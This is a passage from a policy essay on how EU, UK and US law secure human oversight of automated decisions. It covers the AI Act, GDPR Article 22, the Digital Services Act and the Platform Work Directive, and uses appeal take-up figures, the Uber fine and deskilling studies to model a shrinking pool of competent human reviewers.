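Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It sets no ratio of overseers to decisions, and qualified people may be hard to find. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law blog, criticises EU technology law for a naive faith in humans, who sometimes serve only as "warm bodies" in the process. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes that the effectiveness of oversight depends on how an organisation implements it.

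Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before a system's first use. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, which groups it may harm, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a national authority of the results.

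An honest assessment of Southland's program might find no problem, because the program is accurate, treats groups fairly, and lets unhappy claimants see an official. The assessment is about harm to people the system affects, and it may harm none of them if the country's officials come to exercise less judgment. The agency's first step might not need an assessment at all, since the Act exempts many systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as spotting incomplete forms.

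In addition to these duties, Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of an adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output, including the system's role in the decision. Douglas (2025) points out in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* that automated systems may replace human decision-making or support it. Article 86 covers both, so an agency can't avoid it by adding an official at the end of the process. But it doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision or a human reviewer.

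### Delivery riders and drivers

The 2024 Platform Work Directive goes further than either of these laws. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and a written statement of reasons for the more serious ones. They can also ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, failing that, pay compensation. These rules protect self-employed couriers as well as employees.

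The directive requires a platform to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system. The representatives can bring in an expert, and the platform normally pays for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country. The platform must also evaluate how automated decisions affect its workers at least every two years, and involve the representatives in the evaluation.

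Consultation lets people other than the affected individual object before a company delegates more decisions to AI. A courier who has never had a bad decision from the app can still ask her representatives to oppose the software that will allocate next year's shifts. But the representatives have no veto, so the company can hear their objections and still go ahead.

A manager could arguably satisfy the rule on dismissals by signing a list of suspensions without judging any of them. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring platforms to have enough competent people with authority to overrule the software, and by protecting them from punishment for doing so. That protection is unusual and sensible, since a platform may see an employee who often overrules the software as costly.

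### What each provision attaches to

| Provision | Holder or duty-bearer | Trigger | Unit | Remedy or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(1) | Individual, though regulators can enforce it unasked | Solely automated decision with a serious effect | One decision | Ban, with three exceptions |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Individual | Such a decision, under the contract or consent exception | One decision | Human intervention, a hearing, a chance to contest |
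| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Putting a high-risk system on the market | One system | Design that lets people oversee it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Using a high-risk system | One system in one organisation | Competent overseers |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies | First use of a high-risk system | One system in one use | Assessment, notified to an authority |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Individual | Adverse decision based on a high-risk system | One decision | Explanation |
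| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Every year, and before critical new features | One service | Risk assessment and mitigation |
| Platform Work Directive, individual rules | Worker | Decision by or with an automated system | One decision | Explanation and review; human-only dismissal |
| Platform Work Directive, collective rules | Workers' representatives | New or changed system; evaluation every two years | One platform's systems | Consultation and a share in the evaluation |

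The unit of assessment is never larger than one company's service or systems. Suppose Southland automates housing benefit, then disability benefit, then student grants, and prepares a thorough assessment each time. All three assessments could be correct, and none would have to mention the other two.

Existing records could give a partial picture of how much judgment has been delegated to AI overall. The national authority receives notice of every fundamental rights assessment in its area, and public bodies must record their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database. But a database entry contains only contact details, a link to the provider's own entry and summaries of the assessments. It doesn't show how many decisions the system makes, or how many of them a human judges. A researcher could use the database to count systems but not to measure the total delegation, because one system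 may decide fifty claims a year and another a million.

### Are systemic risks an exception?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, looks like the best candidate. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and civic discourse. A platform can't defend itself by arguing that each of its rankings was harmless, because the law is about their combined effect. This partly matches the accumulation argument that Engin and colleagues made about recommender systems.

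It also requires the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, to publish a yearly report with the Commission on the most prominent and recurrent risks across these services, rather than at a single company.

Another part of the DSA comes even closer to measuring delegation. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give the user reasons and say whether it used automated means. All but small platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that records whether each decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated. Anyone can therefore calculate what share of these decisions software made alone. Nobody can do that for benefit claims, but the database shows that the figure is not especially hard to collect.

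The DSA is only a partial exception. The database leaves out decisions to keep a post up and the far more numerous decisions about what to show people. The list of systemic risks doesn't include the loss of human judgment. A platform might treat that loss as a matter of civic discourse, but the law doesn't require it to. Users who complain about a moderation decision are entitled to an answer that doesn't rest solely on automated means, which is again a right to have one's own case reviewed.

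The AI Act places its own systemic-risk duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. These providers are well placed to see the larger pattern of delegation, since the same model may draft budgets in one ministry and assess claims in another. But the code of practice that explains how to comply focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition would not cover Southland's program, which Southland could still shut down.

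### Delays and a proposed rewrite

Many of these duties don't apply yet. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes intended to simplify EU digital law (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The Council, in which member states' governments vote, gave final approval to the part on AI in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the changes took effect in July.

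They postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists the duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system among the rules given fixed new dates. So for another year, a benefits agency in the EU has to worry about Article 22 much more than about Articles 14, 26 and 27.

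The part on data, which is still under negotiation, would change Article 22. The Commission wanted the article to state that a decision with serious effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three permitted cases. For contracts, it would no longer matter whether a human could have made the decision.

The first change is less alarming than it looks, because "only where" still forbids everything outside the exceptions, and a rule in this form would have ended the old dispute about whether people must object. The second change matters more. Under the 2018 guidelines, a company that relies on the contract exception has to show that no less intrusive method would work, and using staff is often less intrusive. If it no longer matters whether a human is available, banks and insurers have much less reason to keep one.

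In *The Digital Omnibus*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, called Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards and opposed weakening it. By March 2026 the Council's first compromise draft appeared to have dropped the new structure, a change EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later version from the Cypriot presidency stated in its preamble that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

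The Council of the EU's draft mandate of 22 June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also returned to Article 22's traditional language of a right. But its preamble kept the Commission's other idea, that the possibility of a human making the decision would not count against a company when assessing whether automation is necessary for a contract. This would make the contract exception in Article 22 easier to use.

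Governments kept negotiating over the summer, so the wording may have changed again before they settled their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The agreed text is 179 pages long (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The German government's main complaint, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), was that the text did not protect trade secrets enough.

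None of this is law. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council and the Commission only after that. Cornelißen warns that every line could still change before they reach a deal. The EU's heads of government had wanted all pending omnibus packages agreed by the end of 2026.

### Britain and California

The United Kingdom has already made a bigger change. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force early in 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on these decisions only where they use sensitive data. Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes any other significant decision by software alone must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention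 and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

In Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, Adams-Prassl describes the result as the end of a general right to a human decision in the UK. A British benefit claimant may nevertheless have a clearer right to a human reviewer than an EU claimant, whose protection depends on the statute that authorised the automation. The British reform abolished most of the ban but kept the appeal. The argument against individual rights therefore applies fully to this real law, since a British agency could lawfully copy Southland as long as it answered everyone who wrote in.

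American proposals have concentrated on employment. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveys a range of "human-in-the-loop" bills. California's SB 947 followed a similar bill that the governor vetoed in October 2025. As introduced, SB 947 would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. This resembles the European rule for couriers but extends to ordinary employees. Employers would still be free to automate many lesser decisions about their workers.

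### Before, after and above the loop

Adams-Prassl concludes that the right to a human decision fails, and proposes that the law promote human agency in other ways. He wants people involved "before, after, and above the loop", the loop being the process that produces each decision. He says in the Oxford article that a human inside the loop may be a good start but often won't work, and doesn't necessarily protect anyone from bias or error.

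The phrases go back to a 2023 blueprint for regulating software that manages workers, which he wrote with several colleagues. In the blueprint, involvement before the loop meant informing and consulting workers before an employer adopts a system, involvement after the loop meant a right to have decisions reviewed, and involvement above the loop meant assessing the system's overall impact. The blueprint also kept a human in the loop for dismissals. The Platform Work Directive contains a version of each of these four measures.

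Involvement before the loop, meaning consultation before a system is adopted, is the most promising approach to cumulative delegation. It takes place while the agency can still choose differently, whereas a review comes after the agency has bought the program, retrained its staff and closed the office where people used to decide claims. The people consulted can also raise issues beyond any one case, including how much the organisation has already automated. An impact assessment could do the same, but only if its terms cover the total amount of judgment delegated, which the assessments in the AI Act do not.

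Workers are also easier to consult than claimants. Couriers share an employer and may have a union, whereas people on housing benefit often have no similar connection or representation. The nearest equivalent for claimants is in Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data and to seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, "where appropriate", which the organisation itself initially decides.

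## How few people contest automated decisions

In the imaginary Southland, 5% of the people the program refused asked for a human reviewer. Real take-up, the share of people entitled to use a right who do use it, is often about as low. The best figures come from online platforms, because the Digital Services Act makes them publish how often users complain. Nobody seems to have a comparable count for Article 22, since the GDPR doesn't require companies or agencies to report how many people invoke it.

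### Complaints to Facebook and TikTok

Under the DSA, users can complain to a platform about a moderation decision for free. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives these figures for the EU in the first half of that year:

| Facebook's decision | Number | Automated | Contested | Reversed, of those contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a post | 23.8 million | 81% | 9.5% | 35% |
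| Closing an account | 108.7 million | 97% | 3.5% | 23% |
| Removing a Marketplace listing | 10.1 million | 52% | 1.4% | 8% |
| Stopping content from earning money | 0.9 million | 100% | 5.9% | 36% |

The last row is the most informative, because software made every one of those decisions and creators stood to lose money. Creators contested about one in seventeen of the decisions. In the other rows, Meta doesn't separate complaints about automated decisions from complaints about human ones. All the rates are approximate, since some complaints concern decisions from before January.

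The figure for accounts needs the most care, because many of the 106 million accounts Meta closed for "account integrity" were presumably fake, with nobody behind them to complain. Contest rates also vary with the reason for a decision. Users contested under 4% of removals for spam, nearly all of which were automated, but 23% of removals for bullying, where humans made most of the decisions. Someone accused of bullying has more to dispute than someone who sent 5,000 identical messages, so the difference doesn't show that people object less to automated decisions.

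TikTok users seem to contest decisions at a similar rate. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which compiles the platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025, shows that TikTok received 15.4 million complaints and reversed 46% of the decisions. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, puts TikTok's moderation at 293,000 actions a month per million users. With the 178 million EU users reported in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content*, that makes about 313 million actions in six months, of which users contested roughly 5%. In the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, 94% of TikTok's removals in the EU involved no human review.

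Even when people contest only a small percentage of decisions, the number of appeals can be large. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

The DSA also lets users take a dispute to an independent body outside the platform, but hardly anyone does. Maynard counted 14,989 of these disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms had decided. The platforms lost 85% of the disputes that reached a decision. That doesn't necessarily mean the original decisions were bad, because the independent body often can't see the disputed content. In most disputes over suspended accounts, the platform doesn't supply the content a reviewer would need, according to Appeals Centre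 Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

### Health insurance and benefits

American health insurers publish better figures than most governments, but these are only an analogue for figures on contested automated decisions. Some insurers use AI to review claims, and the data don't show whether a person or a program made a particular decision.

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans sold on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and customers appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, or 0.3%. Insurers upheld about two-thirds of the appealed denials. Customers took only 4% of those failed appeals to an outside reviewer.

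Patients probably had no reason to appeal many of the 85 million denials. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% concerned whether the treatment was medically necessary.

People contest decisions at a much higher rate in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme for older people, where insurers often have to approve a treatment before the patient gets it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 81% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. It probably helps that a doctor has already recommended the treatment and the patient is still waiting for it.

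Benefit appeals look similar. For years, British claimants have appealed fewer than one in ten initial decisions on personal independence payment, a disability benefit, and have won most of the cases that reached a tribunal hearing. This is also an analogue for automated decisions, because officials decide these claims.

### From take-up to the share that humans judge

If an agency automates all its decisions and everyone may ask for a review, a short formula gives the share of decisions that a human still judges:

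*H = t × i*

Here *t* is take-up and *i* is the share of reviews that are independent rather than nominal. If there are a million decisions, take-up is 5% and half the reviews are independent, humans judge 25,000 cases, or 2.5%.

For Southland, the result has to be multiplied by 20%, because only refusals trigger the right there. The next table applies the real take-up rates to Southland's 200,000 refusals.

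| Take-up as for | Requests for review | Share of all claims judged by a human, if every review is independent | If half are |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans (0.3%) | about 620 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Facebook accounts (3.5%) | 7,000 | 0.7% | 0.35% |
| Facebook posts (9.5%) | 19,000 | 1.9% | 0.95% |
| Medicare Advantage (11.5%) | 23,000 | 2.3% | 1.15% |
| Everyone refused (100%) | 200,000 | 20% | 10% |

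These differences matter a lot to the people affected, but even at the highest actual rate, software alone decides more than 97% of claims.

Platforms and insurers publish figures for *t*, but hardly anyone publishes *i*. Meta reports that the median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to resolve. That figure includes any time spent in a queue, so readers can't tell from it how long a reviewer spent considering the post.

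The two quantities also affect each other. If Southland extended the right to all million claimants and they all used it, twenty-minute reviews would take about 333,000 staff hours a year, which would use up all the labour it had saved by automating. If it kept only its two current reviewers, they would have less than thirteen seconds for each claim, so *i* would be close to zero even though take-up would be 100%.

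### Naming, blaming and claiming

People don't complain about most of the things that go wrong in their lives. In a 1980 article on how disputes emerge, William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat divided the path to a dispute into three stages. A person has to notice an injury (naming), hold someone else responsible for it (blaming), and ask that person or institution to put it right (claiming). People drop out at every stage, so the disputes that reach an official are a small and unrepresentative sample of the injuries.

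People may not contest an automated decision because they don't know that a machine was involved. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that people are often unaware of AI that affects them and their rights. Someone who believes that an official refused their claim has no reason to ask for human review. People may also not know what they are entitled to. In a 2023 survey cited by KFF, 51% of American consumers were unsure whether they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

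Even people who know that a program made a decision may not be able to see that it harmed them. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) pointed out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that people can't easily tell whether an opaque system has discriminated against them. He also warned that many small decisions can add up to a large effect, for example if AI pricing leads some groups to pay consistently more. A customer who pays €2 extra for a train ticket doesn't know what other passengers paid.

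Assigning blame is also harder when several organisations share the work. The Joint Committee objected that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that gaps between regulators will leave some people without redress. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator, and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Such a regulator could investigate a system without waiting for a claimant to understand it.

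People who do make a claim face costs and delay. A patient may need treatment this week, but an appeal takes time and paperwork. Facebook's process is free and fast by comparison, but Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Commission thinks Meta makes it difficult for users to explain why they disagree with a decision. Meta denies breaking the law. Platforms can also penalise users who complain too often. Maynard found that platforms suspended users 1.65 million times in six months for "manifestly unfounded complaints", with YouTube responsible for over 90% of the suspensions.

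Better notices and simpler forms could reduce all these obstacles, but people would still have no reason to contest a favourable decision. Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024, and those patients had nothing to contest, nor did Southland's 800,000 successful claimants. Their country may lose something when officials no longer judge claims, but none of the claimants has suffered an injury they could name, so the process Felstiner and his colleagues described never starts.

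### What job seekers want

A recent experiment suggests that people care about having a human involved, at least when it takes them no effort, so low take-up may not mean that they are indifferent. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which of each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The systems differed at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection, or an independent audit for bias. Because these features varied separately, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

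People were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the decision with help from AI, about the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The right to a human review after rejection added 16 points, the option of a human from the start added 13, and a bias audit added 7.

Wang and colleagues found that the value people placed on an appeal hardly changed between an error rate of 10% and one of 30%. If people wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher rate. Perhaps people see the right to appeal as a sign of respect, but they might also doubt that an appeal would work in a system that is wrong so often. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

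Take-up is therefore a poor measure of how much people value a right. Most people with fire insurance never make a claim, but they would object if someone cancelled the policy. However, the appeals in the experiment cost nothing and took no time, and nobody had to decide whether to file one.

Two of the results are awkward for anyone who wants to protect human judgment as a whole. The bias audit, the only feature offered that checks a system across many cases, was the least popular. Job seekers also had only a slight preference (3 points) for a human who decides on every application over one who sees only those the AI lets through. Under the second arrangement, no human looks at the applicants the AI rejects.

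### Does low take-up mean that the decisions are good?

Perhaps few people complain because the software is usually right. The high success rates among those who do complain do not refute this, because people with a strong case are more likely to complain.

The success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals can't establish how many refusals were wrong. Successful appeals overturned about 9% of all refusals. If every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, insurers got at most 9% wrong. If the unappealed refusals were as weak as the appealed ones, insurers got about 81% wrong. A reversal also doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake, since the first request may have lacked the right documents, as KFF notes.

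Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that about one in ten of its removals worldwide was wrong. Suppose the same was true of the 23.8 million posts that Facebook removed in the EU earlier that year, and that Facebook restored every wrongly removed post that users complained about, and no others. It would then have removed about 2.4 million posts wrongly and restored 786,000 of them. On these assumptions, users contested a third of the wrongful removals but only 7% of the correct ones.

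This rough calculation relies on the company's own estimate, but it gives some support to both sides. People complained nearly five times as often when they had good reason to, so low take-up is partly a sign of good decisions. But two-thirds of the mistakes went uncorrected. To find those, a company or regulator has to check a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody contested.

If the reply is entirely correct and people stay silent because the software is right, individual claimants have little to complain about. But as the software improves, fewer people have a reason to ask for a review, so humans judge an even smaller share of decisions, and the formula gives its lowest values for the best systems.

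### The Uber fine

A right that people rarely use may still act as a deterrent, because a company that knows it could face a complaint may take more care with everyone. The best recent example is a case against Uber, which began with a complaint on behalf of a small fraction of its drivers.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software to suspend some drivers in Europe whose trips showed signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. That authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for not informing drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU.

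On 17 August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber a further €824,990,000 for the automated decisions themselves. It found that no human had been involved when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The fine would be the second-largest yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

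Uber called the fine disproportionate and plans to appeal. It told Sterling that the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent removals, and that it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the French drivers find out how Uber made decisions about them, is preparing a class action for compensation.

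The authority calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, so the small number of drivers who had complained had little effect on its size. Other companies now have a strong reason to have a person review a suspension before it takes effect. But getting from the complaint to the decision took six years and an organised group, and a court could still reduce or cancel the fine.

The deterrent also came more from the ban on solely automated decisions than from the drivers' right to a review. Reviews alone give a company or agency a reason to improve its program, but no reason to have people judge more cases. If Southland's officials reverse 2,000 refusals a year, for example, the agency can improve its program so that they reverse fewer.

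Something similar may be happening in American health insurance. In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, compared with 43% in marketplace plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested this as one explanation, because it gives insurers a reason to consider appeals carefully. But patients still have to make the first appeal, and nearly nine in ten refusals are never appealed.

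## Why human review needs a supply of competent reviewers

The share of reviews that are independent, *i* in the formula, depends on who does them. In the first housing case, an official saw that the program had counted a one-off payment as regular income. People mostly learn to spot such errors by deciding thousands of ordinary claims, nearly all of which have no errors. A right to a competent reviewer relies on somebody having done that ordinary work, which automation takes away.

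The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about people who monitor automated industrial plants. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises it, automation leaves people the hardest tasks, lets their skills for those tasks fade from disuse, and makes them watch for faults, which they do badly. Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of her day had years of experience running plants by hand, which their successors would lack. She thought the most reliable systems, which rarely need a human, might require the most spending on training.

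Office workers can also lose skills when software does their work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, cites a 2023 case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to handle its clients' fixed assets. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves.

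### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The software was on some days and off others, so *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how the same 19 doctors performed without it before and after it arrived. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which wasn't significantly different from the original rate once the researchers had adjusted for other factors.

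There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost their skill. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors might miss more, and that three months is a very short time to lose a skill built over 27 years. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no figures for how long the doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect what they found.

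A later Norwegian trial found no clear evidence of lasting skill loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest change in either direction.

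Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps regular use makes people look less carefully, and they recover when it ends. That would be good news for medicine but less so for reviewers, who work with the program's output every day and never have a period without it in which to recover.

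Evidence of this kind is still scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Neither trial included anyone who had learned the job with AI from the start, since even the Norwegian beginners had done at least 100 colonoscopies. A position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, calls the danger for such people "never-skilling".

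### People who learn with AI

Experiments on students are more informative about beginners, and their results depend on how the AI helps. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, a plain GPT-4 tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48%, but the students then scored 17% lower than the control group in an exam without it. Another group, whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions, did even better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. In another experiment, with 211 people, those given access to an AI assistant later scored higher without it, and the gains were concentrated among those who had asked it to explain things.

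In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their assisted scores overstated their ability. They chose whether to ask, so some of them may already have been weaker at puzzles. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population, because the large datasets record what people produce with AI, not what they can do without it.

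Inexperience also makes people more likely to defer to a machine that is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, even the most experienced were right only 46% of the time, and the least experienced 20%.

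In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 government policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that such policies can make matters worse by lending flawed systems legitimacy and creating a false sense of security. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that human oversight works for a particular system before they adopt it. But testing today's officials, who learned the job without the system, provides little evidence of how their successors will do.

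### Fewer beginners

If companies hire fewer beginners, they will eventually have fewer experts. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) warns that this would shrink the pool of people able to evaluate AI output and raise the cost of each check. It cites a 16% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. It also cites a 25% fall in new graduates hired by big technology companies between 2023 and 2024. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a 19% employment gap between young workers in the most exposed jobs and their peers.

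AI may not be the main cause of the fall in junior software jobs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists other explanations, including higher interest rates, changes to the tax code, and companies correcting for hiring too many people after 2021. Studies that compare workers within the same firms find that AI has had an effect only recently, if at all. Much of the evidence also comes from software, where tests often catch bad programs. There seem to be no comparable figures for benefits officers or tribunal members, so whether their supply is shrinking is mostly a guess.

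### A model of the reviewer pool

The reviewer pool is everyone able to judge a kind of case competently without relying on the machine under review. A simple formula describes how it changes:

*R*(next year) = *s* × *R*(this year) + *h* / *k*

Here *R* is the number of competent reviewers and *s* is the share who remain available and competent from one year to the next. Trainees decide *h* ordinary cases a year by themselves, and each must decide *k* cases to become competent. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) has a more elaborate model with the same structure, in which future capacity is the part of today's capacity that remains plus what new practice and training add.

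Suppose that before automation, Southland had 150 competent officials, of whom 15 left each year. A trainee had to decide 15,000 claims to become competent, which took nearly three years, so training 15 replacements a year required 225,000 claims annually. The competent officials decided the rest of the year's million claims, and their number stayed at 150.

Then the program takes over. Only competent officials may review its refusals, so trainees decide nothing and *h* falls to zero. The pool now loses a fifth of its members each year instead of a tenth, because former officials find other jobs or forget the rules. Suppose also that the agency can rehire anyone still competent, and that a review takes twenty minutes, as before.

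| Years after automation | Competent reviewers | Reviews they could do in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 792,000 |
| 5 | 49 | 260,000 |
| 10 | 16 | 85,000 |
| 15 | 5 | 28,000 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 9,100 |

In the twentieth year, 10,000 people ask for a review, the same number as in every earlier year, but the country can competently review only 9,100 cases. The law hasn't changed and the agency wants to obey it, but about 900 people have a right that nobody can honour. The agency can make them wait, or it can have someone who doesn't understand their claims sign off on them.

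The shortage would appear much sooner in a bad year. If all 200,000 people refused by the program asked for a review because of a faulty update, Southland would need 38 reviewers, and it has fewer than that after seven years. These dates depend heavily on how quickly people leave the pool. If only a tenth left each year, Southland would have too few reviewers for a bad year after 14 years, and too few for a normal year after 42.

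Southland could slow the decline by letting trainees decide the reviews. Ten thousand cases a year would give enough practice to train two people every three years, which would sustain a pool of six or seven reviewers if annual departures returned to a tenth of the pool. That would be more than enough reviewers for a normal year, but far too few for a bad one. Claimants who had asked for a competent reviewer would also get a trainee instead. And because the trainees would see only contested refusals, they might never learn what an ordinary good claim looks like.

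The pool of competent reviewers is a public good in that it protects everyone who might need a reviewer, whether or not they contributed to it. Claimants still compete for reviewers in a bad year, because each reviewer can read only one file at a time. A claimant can demand a competent reviewer today, but she can't retroactively require the agency to have given trainees 225,000 claims a year for the past decade. If she volunteered to let a trainee decide her claim, she would wait longer for her money and provide only one fifteen-thousandth of the practice needed to train one reviewer.

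Employers have a similar problem, since each would rather hire an expert than pay to train one who may leave. Fan lists several recent economics papers that model how automating entry-level tasks removes the work through which juniors learn skills. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, even decision-makers who know that skills will fade may keep only a small reserve, because having people do the work reduces speed and volume. The AI Act's duty to appoint competent overseers doesn't require anyone to train future ones.

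### Nevada's unemployment appeals

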